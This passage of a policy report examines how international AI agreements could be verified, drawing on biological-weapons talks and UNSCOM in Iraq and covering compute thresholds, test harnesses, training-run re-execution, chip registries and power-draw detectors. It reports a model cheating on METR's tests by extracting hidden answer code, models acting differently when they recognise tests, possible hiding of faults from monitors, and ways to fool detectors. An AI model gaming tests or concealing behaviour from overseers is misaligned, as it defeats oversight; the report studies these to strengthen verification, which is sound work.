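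The talks broke up on 18 August 2001 without even agreeing on a final report, according to the Acronym Institute (2001). They might have failed even if the United States had not rejected the protocol, because some states wanted it to end separate export controls on biological equipment, a change the United States and its allies would not accept.

Members returned to verification only in 2022, when they set up a new working group. By the end of its August 2026 session, they had agreed or provisionally agreed 93.5 per cent of its draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). This includes almost all the paragraphs on verification, but those paragraphs describe what future discussions might cover and would not create an inspectorate. The last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador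 who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the whole process could collapse if that session ends without agreement.

### What inspectors found in Iraq, and what the spying charge cost them

Iraq offers the strongest evidence against Mahley's claim that even very intrusive inspections would reveal little about biological weapons. In 1991 the Security Council widened the powers of nuclear inspectors there and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM's inspectors could enter any site without notice, question officials, take documents and fly over the country.

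Iraq denied having made biological weapons and told inspectors that Al Hakam, a plant in the desert south-west of Baghdad, produced animal feed. The breakthrough came when inspectors learned from suppliers' trade records that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraq said the medium was for hospitals, but its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year.

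On 1 July 1995, after months of questions about the missing growth medium, Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin at Al Hakam. Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programmes, defected in August. Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. UNSCOM supervised the demolition of Al Hakam in 1996.

Inspectors exposed a programme that Iraq had hidden for four years, but they had powers that no government would normally grant. Iraq had accepted those powers after losing a war, and it was under sanctions. Even then, inspectors could not establish Al Hakam's purpose just by entering the site. They needed the import records to show that Iraq's explanation was false.

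UNSCOM depended on governments for much of its staff, equipment and intelligence. It intercepted the communications of Iraqi security units to discover how Iraq was hiding weapons. Some of those units also protected Saddam Hussein, so the intercepts could also help a foreign government that wanted to overthrow or kill him. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work to spy on Iraq for its own purposes, and US officials confirmed to reporters that spying had taken place under UN cover. UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, denied knowingly helping.

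By then the inspectors had left, just before American and British air strikes in December 1998, and Iraq refused to let them back. The reports made UNSCOM much harder to defend, even among governments that wanted inspections to continue. A year later the Security Council replaced it with a commission whose inspectors were UN employees rather than staff on loan from governments. Inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002.

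### Which treaty would fit AI better?

Frontier AI training has fewer sites to inspect than chemistry or biology, because only a small number of companies do it and they need large data centres. Examiners could plausibly visit every site, whereas the OPCW had to choose among thousands of chemical plants. Mahley complained that biological visits would fall mainly on countries with little to hide. AI visits would go where they are needed, mainly to the United States and China, but these are also two of the countries best able to refuse them. Beyond frontier training, anyone with a modest number of chips can modify a published model, so an inspectorate that tried to cover all such work would face the same problem as one that tried to cover every biology laboratory.

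Dual use makes AI more like biology than chemistry. The OPCW can put sarin in Schedule 1 because hardly anyone needs it for a peaceful purpose. A training run has no comparable ingredient, since the training that makes a model better at programming can also make it better at breaking into computers. A threshold in FLOP could decide which runs a government must declare, much as the OPCW uses thresholds in tonnes for chemicals, but an examiner would still have to test the model to learn whether it was dangerous. The threshold would also go out of date as better training methods reduced the computation needed to produce a given ability, whereas the lethal dose of sarin doesn't change.

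Commercial secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle for AI than it was for either treaty. An OPCW inspector can often answer the main question with a short list of matching chemicals. The company can keep its recipe secret, and during a challenge inspection the host can switch off its computers. In an AI laboratory, most of the evidence is on the computers, and the weights and training methods account for much of the company's value. Technical ways of protecting those secrets might help. Laboratories and governments could also hold practice visits at a few volunteer sites, like those of the 1990s, to find out how much examiners need to see. The main US chemical industry association helped shape the chemical inspection rules and supported the treaty, while its pharmaceutical counterpart opposed random visits to biology sites.

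Chemical inspectors' clearest advantage over AI evaluators is that they can analyse physical traces. Two competent laboratories should agree on what a chemical sample is, as they should with uranium, but two teams testing the same checkpoint may reach different conclusions because one used better prompts. Organisers could reduce that problem with proficiency tests in which they train a hidden ability into a model, give copies to several teams and designate only those that find it.

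Inspectors could also look for discrepancies like the one that exposed Iraq's growth medium, such as a country importing far more AI chips than its declared data centres contain. Purchases and electricity use might reveal a large undeclared data centre, but they would be much less useful for detecting an undeclared training run in a declared one, because the run would use the same chips and power as lawful work.

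## What would an examiner need to see in a training run?

To find out what a data centre is training, an examiner needs the laboratory's records, copies of the model from several points in the run, the training code, and interviews with the people in charge. Testing the finished model just before release provides only a small part of this information.

### From plan to release

Before a training run starts, the developer chooses the size of the model, the training data and the number of chips, and somebody approves the cost. An examiner cannot test anything yet, but can ask for the plan and any risk assessment, and later compare them with what the laboratory did. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, lists material that a company could open to auditors, including approval emails, board minutes and records of how the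 company allocated its computing power.

During pre-training, the main evidence is in the compute logs and the data records. The logs record which chips worked on which job and for how long, so an examiner can check whether the run was about as large as planned, provided the logs are accurate. The data records show where the text came from and what the developer filtered out, such as instructions for growing dangerous viruses. The examiner can also load and test a checkpoint, but at this stage a model mostly continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably follow instructions. A poor test result therefore reveals little about what the model will be able to do after further training.

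During reinforcement learning, the model starts to carry out tasks and is graded on them. This practice often takes place in a training environment, such as a simulated computer with files, software tools and a scoring program. Examiners need to see these environments because a flawed scoring program can teach the model reward hacking, and a badly sealed environment can let it reach real computers.

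An examiner would also want the monitoring records. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had not previously monitored every run in which a model used tools. It now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. The examiner could ask to see every such alert, how long staff took to respond, and whether they dismissed it.

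Employees often use a new model in their own work before anyone outside the company can. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of one model revealed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI then paused access. For a later model, GPT-6 Astra, it introduced a compulsory alignment evaluation before wider internal use. An examiner could ask for the pass mark, the result and the name of whoever approved the model. Interviews are useful here too, because staff may not make decisions the way the written policy describes.

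At release, the examiner can finally test the product that the public will use, including its filters and other safeguards. The findings may soon be out of date, since the developer can change the model or its safeguards a week later. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

### Why a test before release comes too late

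A pre-release test can stop a company from selling a dangerous model, but it comes too late to prevent harm during training, such as a break-in by an agent or the theft of a checkpoint. In its August statement, OpenAI acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and it was delaying its largest planned run while it tried out its safeguards on smaller runs.

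Existing rules still focus on release. California's frontier AI law, *SB 53* (2025), does not require a developer to publish a report on a model until it "deploys" the model, which means making it available to a third party. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A laboratory could therefore train a model and use it for weeks between two summaries. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's risk assessments under Californian and EU law, applies to externally deployed models and only "in some cases" to internal ones.

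METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that developers' policies typically provide for evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment. An international body could ask for the results at agreed points, such as before a model first gets tools that could reach the internet and again before employees start using it. Tying examinations to these events would work better than a fixed calendar, because a very short run could finish between scheduled examinations.

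### How fast a run can finish

For a standard language model, engineers estimate the computation in a training run with a simple formula:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are essentially the model's weights, and the tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training data. To process one token, the computer performs about two operations for each weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more per weight. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

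The European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* give developers this formula and a second one based on hardware. The second multiplies the number of chips, the running time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed it achieves. Nvidia's H100 chip peaks at 989 trillion operations a second. At about 40 per cent of that speed, it performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 100,000 chips perform 4 × 10^19 and would finish the example run in 900,000 seconds, or about ten days.

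An examiner who has both the model's design and the chip logs can compare the two estimates. If the logs show twice as much computation as the design requires, the laboratory has to explain the rest. Many newer models use only part of their weights for each token, so the formula should count only that part.

If an examiner visited every 30 days and the run could start on any day, the run would begin and end between visits about two times in three. The examiner would then depend on whatever logs and checkpoints the laboratory had kept. This strengthens the case for daily electronic declarations like those that nuclear fuel factories send to the IAEA.

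The example run uses well over the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP but only about a third of California's 10^26. The same 100,000 chips would pass the EU threshold in just under three days and California's in about 29. According to the trade news site PPC Land, developers have two weeks to notify the Commission after a model meets the EU threshold or after they come to expect that it will. A developer that settled its plan on the day training began could therefore finish the run before the notification was due.

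The Commission also accepts estimates within a 30 per cent margin of error, so a developer that reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith could have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold.

### What a compute threshold misses

Developers can estimate how much computation a training run will use before it starts, which makes a threshold practical, but the amount of computation is a poor guide to how dangerous a model will be.

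Reinforcement learning is one reason an examiner would need more than a count of the computation used in training. The model may make thousands of attempts at a task, and the chips can spend much of their time producing attempts rather than adjusting weights. California counts reinforcement learning towards its threshold. The Commission counts computation that adds to the model's abilities, but developers may leave out the computation used to train the separate models that score the attempts. Even with a perfect count, a short period of practice on hacking tasks could make a model considerably more dangerous while adding little to the total from pre-training. In chip logs alone, that practice might also look much like serving customers.

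Distillation is another. A developer can train a small model on the output of a large one, and the small model acquires some of the large one's abilities with a fraction of the compute. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example writes 5 trillion tokens of private training text for a model with 30 billion parameters. Training the small model takes 9 × 10^23 FLOP. Under the Commission's rules, the developer must also count the compute used to write the text, about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, but not the 3.6 × 10^25 it used to train the large model. The total is 4.9 × 10^24, just under half the EU threshold. California's definition of a frontier model does not mention distillation.

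A model's performance can also change after training, depending on how much it computes before each answer. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. In the same test set-up, and with no further training, Astra scored 17.5 per cent at the low setting for reasoning effort and 62.7 per cent at the maximum. But it scored 35.2 per cent with the setting at "none", more than at low, and the whole test cost less at maximum effort than at low. A law that counts only training computation would treat Astra as the same model at every setting.

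By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model, considering, among other things, whether outsiders could verify who is covered. An international threshold would need the same kind of regular review, and a way to cover models that fall below it but show dangerous capabilities in tests.

### What each kind of access can answer

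Many outside testers can only send a model questions and read its answers, which researchers call black-box access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that this was not enough in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) made a better case for queries, which it treated as the minimum for an informative audit. An examiner can easily repeat queries and use them on any model, whatever its internal design, and the company exposes less than it would with deeper access. The paper's claim that the answers are guaranteed to reflect behaviour in practice now looks too strong, because a model may recognise a test and behave differently.

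Each kind of access suits a different question:

| Access | What the examiner does | Question it can answer | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries with safeguards on | Uses the model as a customer would | Does the product refuse dangerous requests? | What the model could do if someone got past the safeguards |
| Queries with safeguards off | Tests a version without filters and with few refusals | What can the model do when nothing holds it back? | Abilities that the examiner's prompts fail to bring out |
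| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on chosen examples | What could a thief or later developer make it do? | Whether the model already had the ability or has just learned it |
| Weights and internal activity | Studies the calculations inside the model as it works | Is the model holding back or reacting to the test? | How to interpret the patterns |
| Documents, logs and interviews | Compares policies with records and staff accounts | Did the laboratory do what it declared? | Anything missing from the records |

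To assess how much damage a stolen model could do, an examiner should start by testing it with the safeguards off, because a thief would remove them. An examiner investigating whether the laboratory ignored a warning needs access to documents and staff, but could work without the model's weights.

Brundage and colleagues combined these kinds of access into four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks or months querying several versions of the model, switching its filters on and off, and interviewing key staff, but they largely accept the company's statements without checking them. At the next level, auditors work for months with samples of logs, records of past incidents and some access to the model's internal workings. They can rerun some of the company's own tests and find out whether it reported only the favourable ones, but they would not detect an undisclosed training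 run, and neither would auditors at the lowest level.

To find a large hidden run, auditors would need continuous access over several years and a reliable account of all the company's computing. The highest audit level, which Brundage and colleagues call "treaty-grade", is meant to withstand deliberate deception. It adds tamper-evident logs, hardware tests, unannounced inspections and several teams that work independently of one another. In January 2026 they considered only the lowest level achievable immediately, but thought the highest might be possible by late 2027 if substantial investment began soon.

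An international body that had to satisfy Washington about a Chinese laboratory and Beijing about an American one would eventually need a level of assurance that nobody can yet provide. Until someone can, it could report usefully on the models it examined but could not guarantee that there were no others.

### How the test set-up changes the result

Two teams can get different results from the same model because of their harnesses as well as their prompts. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, and it determines, for example, what the model can carry over from one move to the next. ARC Prize tested Astra on its puzzle games with two harnesses. The standard harness let Astra keep only the notes it chose to write down, and Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent. The other used OpenAI features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations,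 and Astra scored 99.9 per cent. It still scored 96.7 per cent with reasoning effort set to "none".

ARC Prize publishes both figures because it uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies and the other to see how well a model performs with its own developer's tools. The two figures are easy to mix up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* noted that many reports, including one of its own, had set Astra's 99.9 per cent beside the 7.8 per cent that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored with the standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described how much better Sol did with different settings.

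An examiner looking for danger should test with the strongest set-up that a determined user could assemble. To compare laboratories, the examiner would also need to test them all with the same set-up, and it should publish the details of both set-ups with every score.

The scoring rules can matter just as much. In June 2026, METR tried to measure Sol's "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time (METR, 2026). The test used more than 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

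METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Leaving out the attempts in which Sol cheated gave 71 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models, but it relied partly on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

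Suppose a treaty required special precautions for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. Sol would be exempt if cheating counted as failure but covered if it counted as success. Governments would need to agree on the scoring rule before they saw the result, or each would have a reason to prefer whichever rule suited its own companies. Examiners should also report cheating separately, because breaking into a test's hidden files is itself a skill, possibly a more worrying one than the skill the test was designed to measure.

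### When a model recognises the test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, undermines the test results if the model then behaves differently.

There is some evidence that models act more safely when they suspect a test. *SayDo* (2026) tested the safety of models that control robots and, where possible, examined their written reasoning for signs of such suspicion. In hazardous tasks, these signs appeared in 19 per cent of single-turn episodes and 6 per cent of those in which the model went on to operate the robot. Most came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39 per cent of the others. If the suspicion caused the difference, a test that the model always recognised would greatly understate the danger.

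The comparison does not prove that it did, because the more obviously artificial episodes might also have had the most obvious hazards. *SayDo* found no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test where refusing might be correct, guessed that the testers wanted it to pour a liquid, and poured it. The GPT models returned their reasoning too rarely to be assessed.

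A model that seems aware of being tested may only be reacting to the familiar format of a test question. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. Examiners can at least measure how recognisable their own tests are, using software from Li and colleagues that compares test transcripts with transcripts from real use.

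Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines reassuring results more than alarming ones. If a model breaks into a well-defended computer during a test, it can do so whether or not it recognised the test. If it behaves perfectly, it may be safe or it may have recognised the test, and an examiner who sees only its answers has little chance of telling which.

METR faced this problem with Sol, even though it could read the model's raw reasoning. It saw the model reason substantially about the test environment and misbehave fairly openly. METR found the openness somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. A future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, since it might have learned to hide them from the company's monitors. METR concluded that an ordinary pre-release test could not rule this out,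 because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

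## Can a laboratory's declarations be checked without exposing its secrets?

A laboratory's declaration can be wrong because it misdescribes a training run or because it leaves one out. An examiner can test whether a declaration is correct by repeating parts of the run and comparing the results. To test whether it is complete, the examiner needs evidence that the laboratory's known chips did only the declared work and that it has no other chips. Both tests could expose the laboratory's most valuable secrets, above all the weights.

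Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, examined rules for computing that occupies thousands of AI chips for months. They concluded that states could eventually verify compliance confidentially by six largely independent methods, three based on technology and three on people. They also expected that cheats could evade the technical methods until research had advanced a good deal. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) was similarly hopeful and argued that early investment would reduce the costs and security concerns. Researchers have since built and tested several of the components, mostly on a single chip or a small model.

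### Repeating parts of a declared run

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out an early design for checking declared runs (Chinchilla was a large language model). It has six steps:

1. At random moments, software built into each AI chip copies the part of the model in the chip's memory and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the data. The inspectors can later read the hash, while the laboratory keeps the copy.
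2. The laboratory also keeps a transcript of the run, with the training data in order, the settings and regular checkpoints. It gives the inspectors only hashes of the transcript, which commit it to one version without revealing the contents.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the laboratory has to produce a transcript that leads to those weights.
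5. Inspectors choose pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. They load the first, repeat the training steps in between and compare the result with the second.
6. If the transcript passes, they can use it to see how much computation the run used and what data went into it, and they can test the model.

The hashes from the chips link the transcript to what those chips ran. Without them, the laboratory could hand over a genuine transcript of a different, harmless run.

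Inspectors do not have to repeat the whole run, because a modest random sample will reveal widespread falsification. If a fraction f of the segments between checkpoints is false and inspectors re-run k of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If 5 per cent of the segments are false, inspectors who check 60 at random will catch the laboratory about 95 per cent of the time. The chance that all 60 are genuine is 0.95^60, or just under 5 per cent. This holds whether the run has a thousand segments or a million.

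Small falsifications are much harder to find. If only 0.1 per cent of the segments are false, 60 re-runs have about a 6 per cent chance of finding one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) calculates that inspectors would need 3,200 samples to detect misreporting on that scale with 96 per cent confidence. A small falsification can still matter, because a few training examples may be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when someone triggers it.

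The calculation assumes that the laboratory commits to its transcript before it learns which segments the inspectors will choose. It also assumes that a false segment always fails the test and a genuine one always passes. Ensuring that genuine segments pass is difficult because AI chips round their results after each addition, and different chips add numbers in different orders. Rerunning a genuine segment can therefore produce slightly different weights.

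Inspectors need a tolerance for these differences that is loose enough to avoid accusing honest laboratories but tight enough to detect cheating. *SciCheck* (2026) sets the tolerance by experiment. The inspector first repeats segments of their own training run, which they know to be honest, and measures each error as a share of the distance the weights moved. The tolerance is the largest of these errors plus a safety margin.

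The AI company Gensyn removed the differences altogether. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters and fixed the order of every calculation, so that anyone can repeat any training step on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same result. Training took about five times as much computing as an efficient conventional run, an overhead of about 400 per cent. At that rate, a ten-day frontier run would take 50 days on the same chips. Shavit had warned that laboratories would accept an overhead of 1 per cent much more easily than one of 20 per cent.

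In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) report a much lower overhead for a method that combines quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour with occasional re-runs. They tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example is 200 times as large as the largest they tested.

A determined government might also forge a transcript. Researchers had already fooled the re-running test that Shavit adapted, and he left a secure version as an open problem. A government hiding a forbidden run might spend more on the forgery than on the run. Shavit suggested making the laboratory commit to its data and settings before training, when it could not know which weights the chips would record. That doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of its own data during training. The laboratory could commit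 to the data in instalments instead, but inspectors would then have to check how the model produced each batch.

### Looking for runs that nobody declared

Even a perfect transcript of one training run cannot reveal a second run on other chips. Inspectors could look for that second run in different places, and some of the available methods are much closer to being usable than others.

| Method | What it could reveal | How ready it is |
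|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Chips missing from declared sites | Proposal that could build on export-control records |
| Random chip inspections | Traces of an undeclared run, or tampering | Proposal that needs chips with secure logs |
| Current sensors | Work unlike the declared work | Tested on single chips |
| Network gateway | Unexplained data entering or leaving a site | Design only |
| Satellite images and public records | Large undeclared sites | Usable now as supporting evidence |
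| Staff interviews | Contradictory accounts | Usable with little new technology |
| Whistleblower programmes | Secret runs or sites | Usable with little new technology |
| National intelligence | Secret runs, sites or purchases | In use for other weapons and treaties |

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on hidden work at a known data centre. The operator can change how much energy each operation uses, for instance by switching to a less precise number format, so the same electricity use could come from the declared work alone or from a lower-energy version of it plus a hidden run. The limit became much tighter when an examiner could also re-run the declared work and learn how much energy it needed. Laboratories that let inspectors check their declared runs would therefore make it easier to rule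 out undeclared ones.

The pattern of a chip's electrical current can reveal more about its work than the total current does. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A detection program learned the patterns of permitted activity (reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle) and flagged anything else, so it needed no examples of cheating. On the test day, it caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among ordinary use, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity.

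Kimpson made the detector fail by adding about 90 seconds of training to the half-hour of reference recordings that set its alarm threshold. The detector then missed the best-disguised training run completely and gave no false alarms that might have warned the examiner. Examiners would have to supervise the reference recordings closely. They would also have to test the detector occasionally with training they had arranged themselves, which would have to resemble the permitted work as closely as a cheat's training might.

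Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters, and Kimpson did not test the method on a run spread across thousands of chips. A company that serves many models would also have many more kinds of permitted work to record. An alarm shows only that a chip did something undeclared, which could have an innocent explanation.

The alternative is to teach a program to recognise training, but a new disguise can defeat it. According to Kimpson, programs in two other studies from 2026 were 97 and 98 per cent accurate on undisguised work. Against one disguise that the programs had not learned, detection fell to 43 per cent in one study and to between 48 and 88 per cent in the other. A second test in the latter study raised detection to at least 98 per cent.

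Another approach is to monitor the data centre's network, because a hidden run is of little use to a laboratory that cannot get the model out. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway that would hash everything entering or leaving the data centre. The laboratory would keep the original data, and examiners could later choose any part and ask the laboratory to show that its declared work accounted for it. The gateway would also rewrite the timing and technical labels of messages, where a cheat might hide information. It would have to sit on every connection, and somebody would have to ensure nobody added another cable or carried out a disk.

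None of this helps with data centres that examiners don't know about. To find them, Shavit proposed registering every AI chip at the factory and recording each later sale. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make sufficiently advanced chips, so a group of governments could plausibly count their output. If chips went missing, the last registered holder would have to explain. The registry could not account for the hundreds of thousands of chips that manufacturers had already sold, some of which governments may never locate.

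Inspectors could also draw random samples from a registry. Shavit assumed that there were ten million AI chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. Inspectors would then need to examine about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. That would take 232 inspectors if each examined 1,000 chips a year. Detecting a run ten times larger would take about a tenth as many inspections, because it would leave traces on more chips or for longer.

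Baker and colleagues point out that methods based on people need the least preparation. The reliability of these methods depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. If 200 employees know about a hidden run and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one will. With ten employees, the chance is less than 10 per cent. A government could reduce both figures by threatening the employees' families, so whistleblower programmes probably offer better protection against a rogue company than against a state hiding its own run.

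National intelligence agencies can find what a laboratory's staff won't reveal, but other governments may be unable to check their findings. An international body could use a tip from an agency to decide where to look, much as UN inspectors in Iraq used suppliers' records, and then search for evidence it could show to everyone.

### Where an examiner could work

According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an ideal verification scheme would show that one side was following the rules while letting both sides keep their most important secrets. Laboratories want to protect their model weights and training methods. Examiners need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that sees them can train its next model to answer them.

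The simplest arrangement is a secure room at the laboratory. Examiners would use the laboratory's computers, leave their own devices outside and take away only an agreed record of their findings, much as IAEA inspectors do with sensitive drawings. But the laboratory would control the computers, so it could see the tests and might load a different model. Examiners could check for a substitution by comparing the model's hash with hashes the laboratory had supplied earlier, provided they trusted the software doing the comparison.

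Shavit's scheme instead uses a small computing cluster that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The laboratory loads the full transcript onto the cluster without showing it to the inspectors, and software confirms that it matches the earlier hashes. The cluster then repeats the chosen segments, runs any agreed tests on the model and reports whether the model passed.

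Such a cluster could be fairly small. Suppose a run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP has 10,000 segments and the inspectors choose 60. Repeating them would take 0.6 per cent of the original computation, or about 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP. 1,000 H100s would need just over six days at the working speed assumed earlier. Physical security is the harder problem. Baker and colleagues include clusters that both sides can guard in their list of things still to be built.

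Confidential computing could let a laboratory and an outside examiner run a test on a computer that one of them doesn't control. The test runs in a secure enclave, a protected part of the computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The chip uses a secret key from its manufacturer to sign a hash of the software it is running. Each side checks that the signed hash matches the software it approved before sending in its model or test questions. When the test is over, the enclave releases the results both sides agreed to share and shuts down.

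This has worked with a commercial model. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private questions about topics such as weapons and cyberattacks. They used one Nvidia H100 in Google's cloud and worked with the non-profit auditing institute AVERI and the benchmark organisation MLCommons. The evaluators did not receive Google's weights, and the enclave was meant to keep their questions from Google. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second set of private questions in the same way. A 2024 trial with the UK's institute and Anthropic used only GPT-2, an old model, and five rows of test data.

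The enclave could also produce a certificate that other countries can check. In *Attestable Audits*, a 2025 protocol, the enclave signs a statement linking the result to hashes of the model and the test. An outsider could then confirm that a particular model passed a particular test without seeing either.

Computing speed is no longer the main obstacle. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that confidential computing slows an 8-billion-parameter model by less than 7 per cent when it is answering questions, and a 70-billion-parameter model hardly at all. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and reviewing one another's code delayed them more than computing speed did. But the method has not yet reached frontier scale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) describes it as suitable for checks on a single chip but not for certifying a whole frontier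 run. Trask and colleagues still listed large clusters as future work in November.

### Would inspection itself leak the secrets?

A well-designed inspection need not add much risk that a model's weights will be stolen. A model with 400 billion parameters fills about 400 gigabytes if each parameter takes one byte. A yes-or-no answer contains one bit, so inspectors who received 1,000 such answers would leave with no more than 125 bytes of information. To steal the model, they would have to break out of the enclave or smuggle a copy from the secure room or cluster. Those are serious risks, but a laboratory already has to protect its weights from employees and hackers.

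Training methods are harder to protect because a valuable one may fit in a sentence. An inspector who interviews engineers or reads the logs could remember that sentence, and encryption would not prevent that. Sensors that can detect hidden training might also reveal how the laboratory trains its models. Kimpson and colleagues cite earlier research in which observers worked out a model's design from a chip's magnetic emissions. The body could keep raw readings in a sealed unit that releases only alarms, and decide in advance which questions inspectors may ask. If an alarm went off, though, inspectors would probably need to see more, and the host would have to choose between exposing its methods and leaving the suspicion unresolved.

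The United States used UNSCOM's inspections as cover for spying, so a host state would also have reason to worry about who inspectors worked for. Using a computer that outputs only "pass" or "fail" would reduce that worry, since even a spy would learn little from the result. But a spy inside a data centre could still learn about its guards, cables and power supply.

### When neither side trusts the other's hardware

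The hardware is the weakest part of these schemes. Confidential computing protects both parties only if the chip's manufacturer and the company running the computer do not collude against them. In the trial of Gemini, Google owned the model, ran the cloud service and signed the certificate attesting that the enclave was genuine. Some of its code was also closed to inspection. AVERI knowingly accepted this, but a Chinese government examiner probably would not.

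An American examiner would have the opposite problem at a Chinese data centre, where the operator could open up the machines. *Crypto x AI* notes that chipmakers have generally achieved low running costs by giving up resistance to physical attacks. Shavit accepted that an owner with unlimited access could defeat a chip's protections, and relied on random inspections to find the damage. Those inspections would not reveal a flaw that the manufacturer had built in. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of ways to check chips during design and manufacture, which concluded that no single technique was good enough against a highly capable attacker. Some of these flaws cannot be repaired after the chip leaves the factory.

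Their gateway does not need a processor that both sides trust. As the hashes leave the data centre, a passive optical splitter sends the laboratory a copy of the light signal, so it can confirm that the inspectors are getting the correct hashes and nothing more. Both sides help to generate any random numbers the device needs, so neither can use them to hide a message. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months, which seems modest for a test of whether the idea works.

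Even with the gateway, somebody has to re-run the hashed work on a computer that the inspectors trust to give correct results and the laboratory trusts with its secrets. Keeping that computer permanently offline would help protect the secrets, since a sabotaged chip would have no network through which to send them, but the chip might still give a false result.

The two sides could guard against that by each supplying a machine with chips it trusted and running the same segment on both in the same sealed room. Donaghy and colleagues' exact arithmetic gives identical results on Nvidia and Apple graphics chips and on ordinary processors, so if sabotage altered one machine's result, the two results would differ. Each government could accept a matching result without trusting the other's supplier. But the laboratory would have to train the whole model in that arithmetic, at about five times the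 usual cost, for the results to be exactly comparable.

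## What access do today's evaluators have, and does it cross borders?

The British and American governments each have an institute that tests frontier models before release, often with the safeguards off, but only when developers agree. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had a legal right to examine models on the EU market. Two of the companies have promised outside evaluators places inside them, and a network of AI institutes compares testing methods. But a foreign examiner has no guaranteed access to an American laboratory. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models, and Britain lost part of its access and had to lobby to recover it.

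### What the British and American institutes can test

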